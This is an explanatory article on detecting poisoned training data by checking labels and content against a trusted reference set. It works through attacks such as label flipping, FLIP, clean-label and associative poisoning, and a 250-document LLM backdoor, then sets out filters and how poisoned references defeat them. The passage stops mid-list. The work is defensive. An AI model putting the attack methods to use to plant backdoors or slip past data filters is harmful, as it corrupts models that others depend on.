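# Detecting poisoned training data by checking labels and content against a trusted reference set

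## What a check of labels against content is meant to catch

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data (these examples are called poisons), and the trained model then does something the attacker wants, at least some of the time. Some defences inspect the trained model, and others change how training works. A simpler approach is to inspect the data before training. The defender looks at how labels and content go together in a small set of trusted examples, then checks whether new data shows the same pattern.

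The check applies to supervised learning, in which each training example consists of content, x, and a label, y. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). The model starts with arbitrary parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The training program feeds in an email, compares the model's guess with the label, and slightly adjusts the parameters to move the guess towards the label. It does this for every example, often many times. The program doesn't check whether the labels are right, so it fits wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

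### How outsiders reach the data

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, observes that many organisations lack the time and money to gather and label their own data, so they collect it from sources they cannot vouch for. Crowd workers supply labels, web pages supply text and images, and outside contractors write examples to order. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, thinks poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists cases. Attackers sent Google's Gmail millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt its spam classifier and get later malicious mail through. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that classifiers would misclassify it. The attackers had a way to influence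 training because both systems kept updating on incoming data.

Models that train once on a huge collection are also vulnerable, and an attacker may need very few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into each training set. With 250 documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. People are already trying to spread such material. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project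 that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. It was unclear at the time how many sites would join and how easily the companies could filter out the code.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. According to NIST, an attacker who tries to do this simply by flipping labels may need to poison a large share of the dataset, and the damage then shows in ordinary accuracy figures. Others want the model to misclassify one particular input. Still others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in the corner of a picture. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wants. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so testing it on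 clean inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor, which is a good reason to look for poison in the data before training.

### Totals and combinations

A dataset can have the expected number of examples with each label and each kind of content, but an unexpected number with a particular combination of the two. For example, a batch (a group of examples that arrive together) might contain 1,000 emails, of which 200 contain the word "invoice" and 500 are spam. In the trusted reference set, half of the emails are spam whether or not they contain "invoice", which gives the expected counts in the table below.

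Now suppose someone who sends fake invoices can change labels in the batch. They relabel 50 of the spam emails containing "invoice" as ham. This alone would lower the spam total to 450, which the defender might notice, so they also relabel 50 unrelated ham emails as spam.

| Emails | Expected from the reference | After 100 label changes |
|---|---|---|
| "invoice", spam | 100 | 50 |
| "invoice", ham | 100 | 150 |
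| no "invoice", spam | 400 | 450 |
| no "invoice", ham | 400 | 350 |
| *all with "invoice"* | *200* | *200* |
| *all spam* | *500* | *500* |

The joint distribution, P(x, y), is how often each combination of content and label occurs. Here the content is only whether one word is present, so the joint distribution has four values, which are 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40 before the attack. Summing over the labels gives the marginal distribution of the content, P(x), which is 0.20 with the word and 0.80 without. Summing over the content gives the marginal distribution of the labels, P(y), which is 0.50 for each label. The attack changes neither P(x) nor P(y).

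What it moves is the conditional distribution, P(y given x) = P(x, y) / P(x), the share of each label among emails with the same content. This is also what a classifier learns to estimate. In the reference, the share of spam among emails with "invoice" is 100/200, or 0.5. In the poisoned batch it is 50/200, or 0.25, while among the other emails it creeps up from 0.5 to 0.5625. The word used to carry no information about spam. A model trained on this batch will treat it as a mark of legitimate mail, which is what the sender of fake invoices was after. (Could a gap of 50 emails be luck? With counts of this size that is a poor explanation, though it takes a significance test to say so properly.)

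### What a poison changes

The invoice attack changes only the labels and leaves the text of every email as it was. Changing labels alone can also plant a backdoor. An attack called FLIP does this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on a private copy of the data that contains a conventional backdoor, including its trigger, and records how the models' parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that make a new model's parameters change in the same way when it trains on the clean photographs. Finally, the attacker picks the photographs whose new labels most strongly contradict the true ones, and changes the labels on those.

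Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran FLIP with 1,500 flipped labels, 3% of the set. When they added a faint ripple to test images of the source class, the model put 99.7% of them in the attacker's class, although no training image contained the ripple. Accuracy on clean images fell by about three points. The attack's success depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, their rerun reached a success rate of 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. Attack success rates need a baseline because a model trained on entirely correct labels still classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, through ordinary confusion.

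Attackers more often change both the content and the label. In BadNets (2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them as the target class, and the model learns to associate the patch with that class. The rest of each image is unchanged, so the new label doesn't match what the image shows, and comparing the two can reveal the mismatch.

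Sometimes the attacker cannot control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus products assign its label. The attacker can then change only the content. A clean-label poison is altered so slightly that a person would still judge its label correct, so checking the label against the content provides very little evidence of poisoning. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that also change the labels.

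An attacker can also poison a dataset without corrupting any single example in it. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) used photographs of faces with yes-or-no labels for features such as wearing lipstick or having a slightly open mouth. To tie two features together, they replaced photographs that showed only one of them with photographs that showed both or neither, keeping the total number of photographs with each feature fixed. The replacements were ordinary photographs with their own labels, so the attack changed only how often the two features appeared together.

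Image generators trained on the altered mix learned the link. For lipstick and an open mouth, the correlation in the generated faces rose from 0.13 to 0.48 in one generator and from 0.02 to 0.20 in another (0 means unrelated, 1 means always together), while the frequency of each feature alone did not change significantly. But this kind of attack takes a lot of data, far more than 250 documents. The effect on that pair became statistically clear once the attacker controlled more than about a tenth of the dataset, and an attack on a different pair replaced 58% of the photographs. Mohus and colleagues tested only generators, but they suggest that the same method would work on a classifier, for instance by tying a medical diagnosis to one gender.

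These categories overlap. The invoice attack is label-only in the sense that the attacker edits only labels, but a detector has to work with the counts, where the attack changes only which features occur together.

### Three simple detectors

How well an attack hides depends on what the defender has recorded about clean data. Mohus and colleagues illustrate this with three deliberately "dumb" detectors. Each stores some statistics of the clean dataset and compares new data with them. Below, N is the number of examples and M is the number of features.

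**Level 0** stores only the size of the dataset, which is one number and takes about N steps to count. It catches an attacker who adds or removes examples, but misses one who edits or swaps them. It would miss the invoice attack, for example, because the dataset has 1,000 emails both before and after.

**Level 1** stores the marginals, which are M numbers, and takes about N × M steps. It would catch a simpler version of the invoice attack that relabels 50 spam emails and leaves the total at 450. It would arguably also catch FLIP. In the run that aimed to turn trucks into deer, Dey and Islam counted 1,209 labels flipped to "deer". At most 203 flips could have removed that label from a real deer, because the other 1,297 were on trucks. The deer class therefore gained at least a thousand members, in a dataset that is supposed to have exactly 5,000 of each class.

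Level 1 does not help against the full invoice attack, or any other associative poisoning, because these attacks leave every marginal unchanged. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of examples with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. Mohus and colleagues define associative poisoning as changing these shares to a + ε, b − ε, c − ε and d + ε. Each marginal is the sum of one share that gains ε and one that loses it, so the two changes cancel. In the emails, the first feature is "invoice", the second is "spam", and ε is −0.05. If two features were unrelated before the attack, their correlation afterwards is ε divided by the square root of the product of the four marginals. Here that is −0.05 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or −0.25, compared with zero in the reference.

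**Level 2** stores how often each pair of features occurs together, which takes about M² numbers and N × M² steps. It catches the invoice attack because it finds 50 emails where it should find 100. It still misses patterns that only show up when three features are considered together. Suppose two words and the spam label are all unrelated, each present in half the emails, and an attacker relabels the batch so that an email is spam exactly when it contains one of the two words but not both. Each word still occurs in spam as often as in ham, and the two words still occur together as often as before, so the pairwise counts don't change even though the two words together now determine the label.

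Mohus and colleagues conclude that such a detector is infeasible in practice, partly because of the computation it requires and partly because the attacker can pick any feature, including one that nobody has listed. Computation is less of a problem for a check of labels against content. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs of words, but this check only needs the 10,000 pairs of a word with the spam label. Unlisted features remain a problem, because a detector can't find a trigger that is not among the features it compares. Even if the feature is listed, a handful of poisons in a very large batch will not shift the frequencies enough to notice.

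### The parts of a filter, and how to count its mistakes

A filter needs a **reference**, the small trusted set that supplies the expected pattern, and **features**, a numerical description of the content that allows examples to be compared. The table above used one word as its feature, but in practice features usually come from a neural network. The filter computes a **score** for each example, a number that measures how badly the label fits the content. For example, the score could be the share of reference emails with the same content that carry a different label. In the invoice batch this gives 0.5 for every email, poisoned or not, because half the reference emails are spam with or without the word. No single email looks odd in such a case, which is why many filters also run a **test** on a whole class or batch. A **threshold** sets how high a score or test result must be to raise an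 alarm. The **action** that follows is to delete the example, correct its label, ask a person, or reject the batch. Dey and Islam divide a label audit into similar parts (feature space, statistic and deletion rule) for a defender who has no trusted data.

Three rates measure how well the filter works. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisons that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, or of clean batches if it judges whole batches. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons.

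Suppose the test raises an alarm on the invoice batch and the filter flags all 150 emails that contain "invoice" and carry the label ham, because that group is 50 larger than it should be. The batch holds 100 poisons and 900 clean emails. The filter catches 50 poisons, a true-positive rate of 50%, and flags 100 clean emails, a false-positive rate of about 11%. Its precision is 50/150, or 33%. If it also flags the other group that grew, the 450 spam emails without the word, it catches every poison, but the false-positive rate rises to 56% and precision falls to 17%. To separate the 50 relabelled emails from the 100 that were correctly labelled ham, the filter would need features that capture more than whether an email contains one word.

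## The trusted reference set

The invoice check needed only four numbers from its reference because the content was a single yes-or-no feature. A neural network describes a photograph or an email with hundreds of numbers, and hardly any two examples share the same ones, so the reference has to include actual examples. For each label, it needs enough clean ones to show what ordinary members of the class look like and how much they vary. A filter can then compare a new example labeled "dog" with the reference dogs.

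Checking new data against a trusted reference set only works if clean new data resembles the reference. *ASSET* (2023), which describes a detector for backdoor poisons, explicitly assumes that the clean reference and the clean part of the training data come from the same distribution. How well this assumption holds depends on the reference's size, purity, class balance and age.

### Size

Defences assume trusted sets of very different sizes, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) list several examples in *SAGE*. A detector that looks for unusual spatial frequencies in images uses 100 clean examples, as does MW-Net, a training method that gives suspect examples less weight. MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, which find or remove backdoors in trained models, use 1,000. De-Pois, a poison filter, uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7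 as that share shrinks to 0.5%.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed number of reference images per class, 30. That is 300 images for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of the training set. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images, it is 6,000 images, or 6%. The number per class is the more useful figure, because reference images of trucks don't help in judging an image of a dog. Suppose one kind of picture makes up 5% of a class. A random draw of 10 references from that class misses it 60% of the time, a draw of 30 misses it 21% of the time, and a draw of 100 almost never misses it.

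SCR rebuilds each new example as a weighted average of references with the same label, and looks for poison in whatever the average fails to reproduce. With few references, the average also misses much of the variation in clean examples. A small reference set also makes the threshold looser. SCR sets it at the average score of a class's m references plus a margin of t × √(1 + 1/m) standard deviations, where t comes from a standard statistical table and grows as m shrinks. At the default setting, the margin is 8.0 standard deviations with 3 references, 2.5 with 30 and 2.4 with 50. A margin of 8.0 can let many poisoned examples through. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues tested sizes from 3 to 50 and found that detection improved up to about 30 references per class and then mostly levelled off, while larger sets continued to reduce false alarms.

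Defences that repair a trained model also work less well when the reference is small. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a reference of 1% of the training data was enough to remove the backdoor from a traffic-sign classifier, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.23% to 70.17%. In *NT-ML* (2025), several older defences failed to remove the backdoor at all with a 1% reference. Results in both papers were better with a 5% reference.

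### Purity

A poisoned example hidden in the reference set makes similar poisoned examples look normal. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage by mixing poisoned examples into the clean sets used by five defences.

| Defence | Poisons in the reference | What the figures measure | Clean reference | Poisoned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 in 100 | poisons detected | 99.95% | 3.11% |
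| MNTD | 10 in 1,000 | backdoored models ranked above clean ones | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 8 in 1,000 | attack success after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 in 1,000 | attack success after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 20 in 100 | accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows, so a single poisoned image left the frequency detector far below chance. Zeng and colleagues overstate their results when they describe a dramatic loss in all five defences with less than 1% of the reference poisoned. They tested only I-BAU below 1%, and MW-Net lost nine points when one-fifth of its reference was mislabelled.

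A newer defence is just as fragile. *GARD* (2026) repairs models that match images with text, using 20 clean images from each of 1,000 classes. It cut one attack's success rate to 0.82%, but adding one poisoned image to the clean set raised the rate to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. Although the set held about 20,000 images, the single poisoned image was one of only 21 in the class the attacker was targeting.

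Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can find poisoned images by hand, as a defender might ask them to do for a reference set. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each of 16 attacks. Each annotator looked through 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both label and image. When the attacker had altered the image but kept its correct label, they missed over 86%, while guessing would have missed about 90%. They also flagged 9% of the clean images.

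Suppose the defender builds a reference from the images that these annotators passed. Against the label-only attack, about 1% of it would still be poison, which is enough to cripple the frequency detector. Against attacks on the image alone, about 9.5% would be poison, hardly better than the 10% at the start. (CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people may do better on larger ones.)

### Extracting a clean subset

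A defender whose data all comes from untrusted sources has no clean set to start from. Zeng and colleagues found that building one from the most typical examples of each class can backfire. Under one clean-label backdoor, a method that kept the images closest to a reconstructed class centre selected 100 images for the dog class, all of them poisoned.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data predicts poisons badly. So it looks for the split of the data that makes this failure as large as possible. Let D be the dataset, B the part to keep, and L the loss, a number for how badly the model's prediction fits an example's label. Training on B gives parameters θ(B). Meta-Sift looks for the B that maximises

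Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over every example z in D but not in B.

B must contain equally many examples of each class and at least half of the data, on the assumption that poisons are a minority.

Trying every split would mean training a model for each one, so Meta-Sift approximates:

1. It trains a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. A second, small network reads each example's loss and gives the example a weight between 0 and 1. A high weight means "keep".
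3. During one more pass, the classifier learns from the weighted examples, while the small network adjusts the weights so that the examples it rejects are the ones the classifier predicts badly.
4. The whole procedure runs several times from different random starts. Each resulting pair of networks weighs a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of the data.
5. Meta-Sift averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class.

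On CIFAR-10, the method picked 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them under all twelve attacks. Larger subsets are less reliably clean. On a traffic-sign dataset, precision held for subsets of up to about 2,000 images (5% of the data) against a clean-label backdoor, and up to about 4,000 against flipped labels.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift tends to select unusually consistent images, because those keep a high weight through all the cropping and blurring. A reference set made of the easiest dog images would be clean but narrow, and a filter using it could flag an unpoisoned photograph of an odd-looking dog.

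### Adding known poisons

Careful inspection finds poisons as well as clean examples, and SAGE keeps both, whereas most defences discard the poisons. Han and colleagues designed it for clean-label attacks. For CIFAR-10 they used only 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a useful classifier, so SAGE learns how to compare images from other data. Han and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. In each training step, the network predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to other, labeled images. Training adjusts the network until images of the same class lie close together. The network then stays fixed. It turns each image into 256 numbers, and SAGE compares two images by the cosine similarity s of their numbers, which is 1 when the numbers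 are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

A candidate's score is a weighted average over the verified examples:

score = Σ exp(τ × sⱼ) × gⱼ / Σ exp(τ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the candidate's similarity to verified example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. τ, which the network learns in training, controls how strongly the most similar examples dominate the score. SAGE deletes the candidate if the score is 0.5 or more.

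Suppose τ is 13, close to a value that Han and colleagues report, and a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. The two poisons have a combined weight of about 241,000 and the 20 clean images about 5,000, so the candidate scores 0.98. A clean candidate with a similarity of 0.6 to the poisons and 0.75 to the clean images of its class scores 0.12.

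The formula doesn't use the candidate's own label, so SAGE checks whether the content resembles known poison, not whether the label matches the content. With a purely clean reference, a filter has to treat every departure from it as suspect, including unusual but harmless examples. Known poisons show which departures suggest poisoning. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average in each of nine settings, covering three attacks that use no trigger.

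The example also shows why purity still matters. If the expert had mistaken one of the two poisons for a clean image, the same candidate would score 0.49 and stay in the training set. Han and colleagues say they didn't test such mistakes. They also assume that the poisons resemble each other, but an attacker could vary them more, although this would weaken the attack somewhat.

Finding the two poisons may take more work than you would expect from the number 22. When 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who catches 14% of the poisons, like the annotators above, must inspect about 1,400 images to find two, and will wrongly flag over a hundred clean ones. SAGE needs a much better inspector, or an incident that has already exposed some of the poisons.

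### Balance

Han and colleagues also tested clean references drawn at random instead of two from each class. With balanced references, two known poisons were enough to find most of the rest, and the filter deleted about 180 to 220 clean images. It took about five known poisons to do comparably well with random references, and the filter deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. The figures for balanced references are hard to reconcile with the paper's own table of deletions, which implies about 350 to 505 clean images for the same three attacks. Even by the table's figures, the filter deleted at most about a third as many clean images with balanced references as with random ones.

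The likely reason is missing classes. If 20 images are drawn at random from ten equally common classes, each class has a 12% chance of being left out, so on average about one class is missing. A clean image from a missing class has no close clean reference, so the known poisons have too much weight in its score.

A reference set with equal numbers per class suits a filter that compares each example with others of its own class. It can give misleading results in a test that compares a whole batch with the reference, because real data is rarely balanced. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) rejected label counts as a sign of poison because some labels in its clean training data had far more examples than others. A clean batch of such data would look wrong next to a balanced reference. *RPP* (2026), which looks for poisons in unbalanced datasets, draws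 its clean set from the same unbalanced distribution as the training data.

A heavily skewed reference set does harm even without an attack. The evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. The FLTrust defence compares each update with one computed from a small trusted set. *FLTrust* (2020) reports that 100 trusted examples were enough as long as their distribution stayed close to that of the training data. *XFED* (2026) reports that a trusted set dominated by one class lowered the model's accuracy without any attack and left it more vulnerable to one.

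Balancing the classes doesn't help with rare groups within a class. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examined EPIc, a defence that removes isolated examples during training and uses no reference set. EPIc removed nearly all the poisons, but also most of the clean examples from one under-represented group. A defence that uses a reference set with no examples from such a group risks making the same mistake.

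### Old and narrow references

Honest data changes over time, so an old reference set describes the data as it used to be. The table shows how three kinds of change affect a filter differently, using the 1,000 emails from the invoice example with no attacker involved.

| Emails | Reference | More spam | More invoices | Invoices become trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice", spam | 100 | 140 | 200 | 50 |
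| "invoice", ham | 100 | 60 | 200 | 150 |
| no "invoice", spam | 400 | 560 | 300 | 450 |
| no "invoice", ham | 400 | 240 | 300 | 350 |
| *share of spam among "invoice" emails* | *0.50* | *0.70* | *0.50* | *0.25* |
| *share of "invoice" among spam emails* | *0.20* | *0.20* | *0.40* | *0.10* |

Under label shift, the label frequencies P(y) change but the content within each class stays the same. Here a wave of spam raises spam's share of emails from 50% to 70%. A filter that compares spam with reference spam detects no change. A filter that checks how often "invoice" emails are spam raises a false alarm, because that share has also risen from 50% to 70%.

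In a change of content (covariate shift), P(x) changes while P(y given x) stays the same. For example, twice as many emails might mention invoices at the end of the tax year, with half of them still spam. The filter that compares spam with reference spam then raises a false alarm. The filter that checks labels does not, but only because the reference set already contains emails that mention invoices. It has no expected label to check against for a kind of email that the reference set lacks.

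In concept shift, P(y given x) changes, so the correct label for the same content can change. Suppose a firm's suppliers start emailing their bills while spammers switch to other lures, so most "invoice" emails are now legitimate. The four counts are exactly those of the poisoned batch in the earlier invoice attack, so no test on these counts can distinguish the honest change from the attack. The defender needs other evidence, such as who supplied the labels or what a recheck of some of the emails shows.

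*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two ways attackers can exploit this confusion. They can inject a fake change while the data is stable to set off a false alarm, or send contradictory data during a real change so that the model adapts wrongly.

*TraceGuard* (2026) measured how much clean data a filter can wrongly delete because of a mismatch. The filter checks pairs of images and captions, and the experiment ran it on collections without any poison, so every deletion was a mistake. It deleted between 5% and 10% of each of three collections when run on them separately, but 20% of an equal mixture of the three. In the mixture, it deleted 5.73% of the pairs from one source and 41.42% of those from another, CC3M, which had lost only 5% on its own. The CC3M pairs were just as clean in the mixture, but the filter was checking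 them alongside different data.

A mismatch can also make the threshold unsuitable even when the score still works. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors a language model in use and measures how often it accepts the next words proposed by a small, clean model. Backdoored answers have a low acceptance rate. But the rate for clean text averaged about 0.68 on news summaries and 0.83 on maths problems, so a threshold that suits maths would flag many clean summaries. Within each kind of text, the acceptance rate still separated clean from backdoored answers well, though least well for the summaries. The paper recommends regularly resetting the threshold using recent data.

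A reference set that only resembles the training data may not be good enough. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven model-repair methods different clean sets of the same size. The repaired models were most accurate on clean images when the set came from the original training data, and noticeably less accurate when it contained brightened, computer-generated or outside images. In plots of the network's features, even the brightened images lay away from their class, and the generated and outside images lay furthest away. The study tested only repairs, but a filter that measures distance in such features would have the same problem.

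An older detector can still work well. *Facade* (2024), which describes a system for detecting malicious insiders at a company, compared older and newer versions of the system's model. The newer ones did slightly better at moderate false-positive rates and about the same at the very low rates where the system operates. How often to refresh a reference set therefore depends on how fast the data changes. Each refresh can also let in poisoned examples, as happened with spam filters that kept learning from incoming mail, so new reference examples need as much checking as the original ones.

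### Keeping some trusted data for grading

A defender also needs trusted data to measure how often the filter is wrong, and this data should be separate from the data used to set up the filter. A reference example compared with a set that includes it will match itself perfectly. SCR would rebuild it exactly, so its score would look better than any new example's. Yang and colleagues therefore leave each reference example out of the set when they compute its score for the threshold.

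This makes the threshold fairer, but error rates measured on the same reference examples are still too optimistic. Suppose a defender sets the threshold just above the highest of 30 reference scores. None of those 30 examples can be flagged, so the measured false-positive rate is zero. A new clean example from the same distribution still has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring higher than all of them, which would flag about 160 images in a clean class of 5,000. Trying several features or thresholds and keeping whichever looks best on the same 30 examples makes the estimate even more optimistic.

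Zeng and colleagues avoided this by grading each defence on separate clean and poisoned data. A defender can likewise set aside part of the trusted set to measure the false-positive rate. Measuring the true-positive rate also requires poisons that weren't used to set up the filter. Researchers have plenty because they planted the poisons themselves, but a defender with 22 verified examples, two of them poisons, can't spare either for testing.

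## Scoring one example, and the features it is scored in

In the invoice example, the score was the share of reference emails with the same content but a different label. Practical scores use similar content rather than identical content. They measure how badly example i's label yᵢ fits its features fᵢ, the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from its content. The formulas below assume that every feature vector has length 1, so the similarity of examples i and j is fᵢ · fⱼ, the same cosine similarity that SAGE uses.

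### Comparing an example with others

Neighbour disagreement is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that carry a different label:

d(i) = (number of the k nearest neighbours j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ) / k

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a yes-or-no rule that deletes an example unless its label is the most common among its neighbours. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) had used the same kind of vote to correct labels instead of deleting examples. According to that paper, the vote also relabels genuine examples where two classes overlap.

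If k is too small, a tight group of poisons can outvote the other examples, and if it is too large, the vote includes examples from other classes. Peri and colleagues reason that k should be more than twice the number of poisons. A defender doesn't know that number, so they suggest setting k to one to two times the size of the largest class. A small class may still have too few clean examples, so they recommend copying its examples until it is as large as the others. Dey and Islam mostly used k = 20. When they tried other values, k = 200 gave the best ranking for one attack and k = 50 for another, and no automatic rule for choosing k worked well for both.

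Vote shares can also be hard to compare between examples. Suppose one image is correctly labelled class 1, and its neighbours split 34%, 33% and 33% between three classes. Another is wrongly labelled class 2, and its neighbours split 60%, 40% and 0%. The share of neighbours that disagree with the label is 0.66 for the correct label and 0.60 for the wrong one, so the correct label looks more suspicious. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) fixes this by dividing the label's share by the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The correct label then scores 0.59 and the wrong one 0.55, where a lower score is more suspicious.

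The centre margin compares an example with class averages instead of individual neighbours. Let μ_c be the average of the features labelled c, rescaled to length 1:

p(i) = (largest fᵢ · μ_c over all classes c) − fᵢ · μ_yᵢ

The margin is zero if the example's own class fits best, and positive if some other class fits better.

An older type of score compares an example only with trusted examples of its own class. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) split a small trusted set by label and built one outlier detector for each class. One of their scores is the distance from a new example to its fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label. The filter deletes the example if this distance is larger than, say, 99% of the distances within the trusted class.

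This filter worked well against poisons designed to do as much damage as possible. On a spam dataset with a trusted set of 200 emails, poisons making up 20% of the training set raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter brought it back to 11.4%. It was less effective against flipped labels, reducing the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%. A relabelled email is still real and often resembles some emails in its new class, whereas the designed poisons lay far from all genuine data. A distance to one class also ignores whether another class would fit better, which the centre margin takes into account.

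### A small example

Suppose a network describes each photograph with only two numbers. An angle is then enough to specify features of length 1. Three trusted photographs of cats lie at 10°, 20° and 30°, and three of dogs lie at 60°, 70° and 80°. A new photograph at 25° is labeled "dog".

The photograph's three nearest neighbours are all cats, so its neighbour disagreement is 3/3, or 1. The centre of the cats is at 20° and the centre of the dogs at 70°. The photograph's similarities to these centres are cos 5° = 0.996 and cos 45° = 0.707, so the centre margin is 0.29. The nearest trusted dog is 35° away, a straight-line distance of 0.60, while each trusted dog has another dog within 0.17. All three scores suggest a wrong label.

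Suppose the defender has no trusted set and instead compares the photograph with the rest of its batch, where the attacker has also relabelled the cats at 20° and 30° as dogs. The "dog" centre is then the average of three dogs and three cats.

| Score | Photograph at 25°, trusted labels | Same photograph, suspect labels | Correctly labelled dog at 65° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement (k = 3) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
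| Centre margin | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Distance to nearest "dog" | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The mislabelled cat now has the same distance score as a real dog. The other two scores still suggest that the cat is mislabelled, but much less clearly.

All three scores can use either trusted or suspect labels. Paudice and colleagues use trusted ones. Peri and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Dey and Islam take their neighbours or centres from the data they are checking, so their methods depend on most nearby labels being right. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that when 40% of the labels were wrong, the distance between classes fell from 10.88 to 4.45, although the features had not changed.

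### Scores from a trained model

A defender who has trained a classifier on the data can use its predictions instead. The usual training loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label:

loss(i) = −log P(yᵢ given xᵢ)

If the model gives our mislabelled photograph a 5% probability of being a dog, the loss is 3.0. If further training raises the probability to 98%, the loss falls to 0.02, though the label is still wrong. The score needs no reference set, but it comes from a model trained on the suspect labels. How well it works also depends on the training settings, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025). The score is less reliable when wrong labels are concentrated in particular classes, as they are in a targeted attack. In *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training*, the precision of selecting clean examples by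 their low loss fell by 13 percentage points when the errors changed from random to concentrated, compared with 3 points for checking whether the model's prediction agreed with the label.

Confident learning is a more careful way to use predictions, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
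2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class among the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of them. If it differs from the given label, count the example as a likely error.

If the threshold is 0.8 for cats and 0.7 for dogs, a photograph labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.85 for cat and 0.15 for dog counts as a mislabelled cat. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25, the method would not count the photograph, because neither class would reach its threshold. Separate thresholds help when a model tends to be more confident about one class than another. To rank the likely errors, a defender can subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label, which gives −0.70 in the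 first case.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds the label errors exactly. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Leopards can be mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but which leopards are mislabelled must be random. The FLIP attack violates this condition because it selects particular photographs. Splitting the data also doesn't remove the poison. With 1,500 flipped labels, each of the four models still trains on about 1,125 of them.

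### One attack, four scores, four feature spaces

These scores all depend on the features, and Dey and Islam tested how much. They used FLIP on CIFAR-10, again with 1,500 of the 50,000 labels flipped. In the attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, 1,416 of the flipped labels were on dog images and 1,499 were changed to "cat". The defender sees the images and labels, has no trusted data, and doesn't know which classes the attacker chose.

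They computed four scores: neighbour disagreement, a version of it that uses the neighbours' similarities instead of counting them, the centre margin, and a trimmed centre margin. To trim, they dropped the 20% of each class furthest from its centre and computed the centre again. They then ran the same four scores, on the same labels, in four feature spaces:

- the last layer before the output of an ordinary image classifier, trained on the poisoned labels;
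- the same layer of the same classifier, trained on the correct labels;
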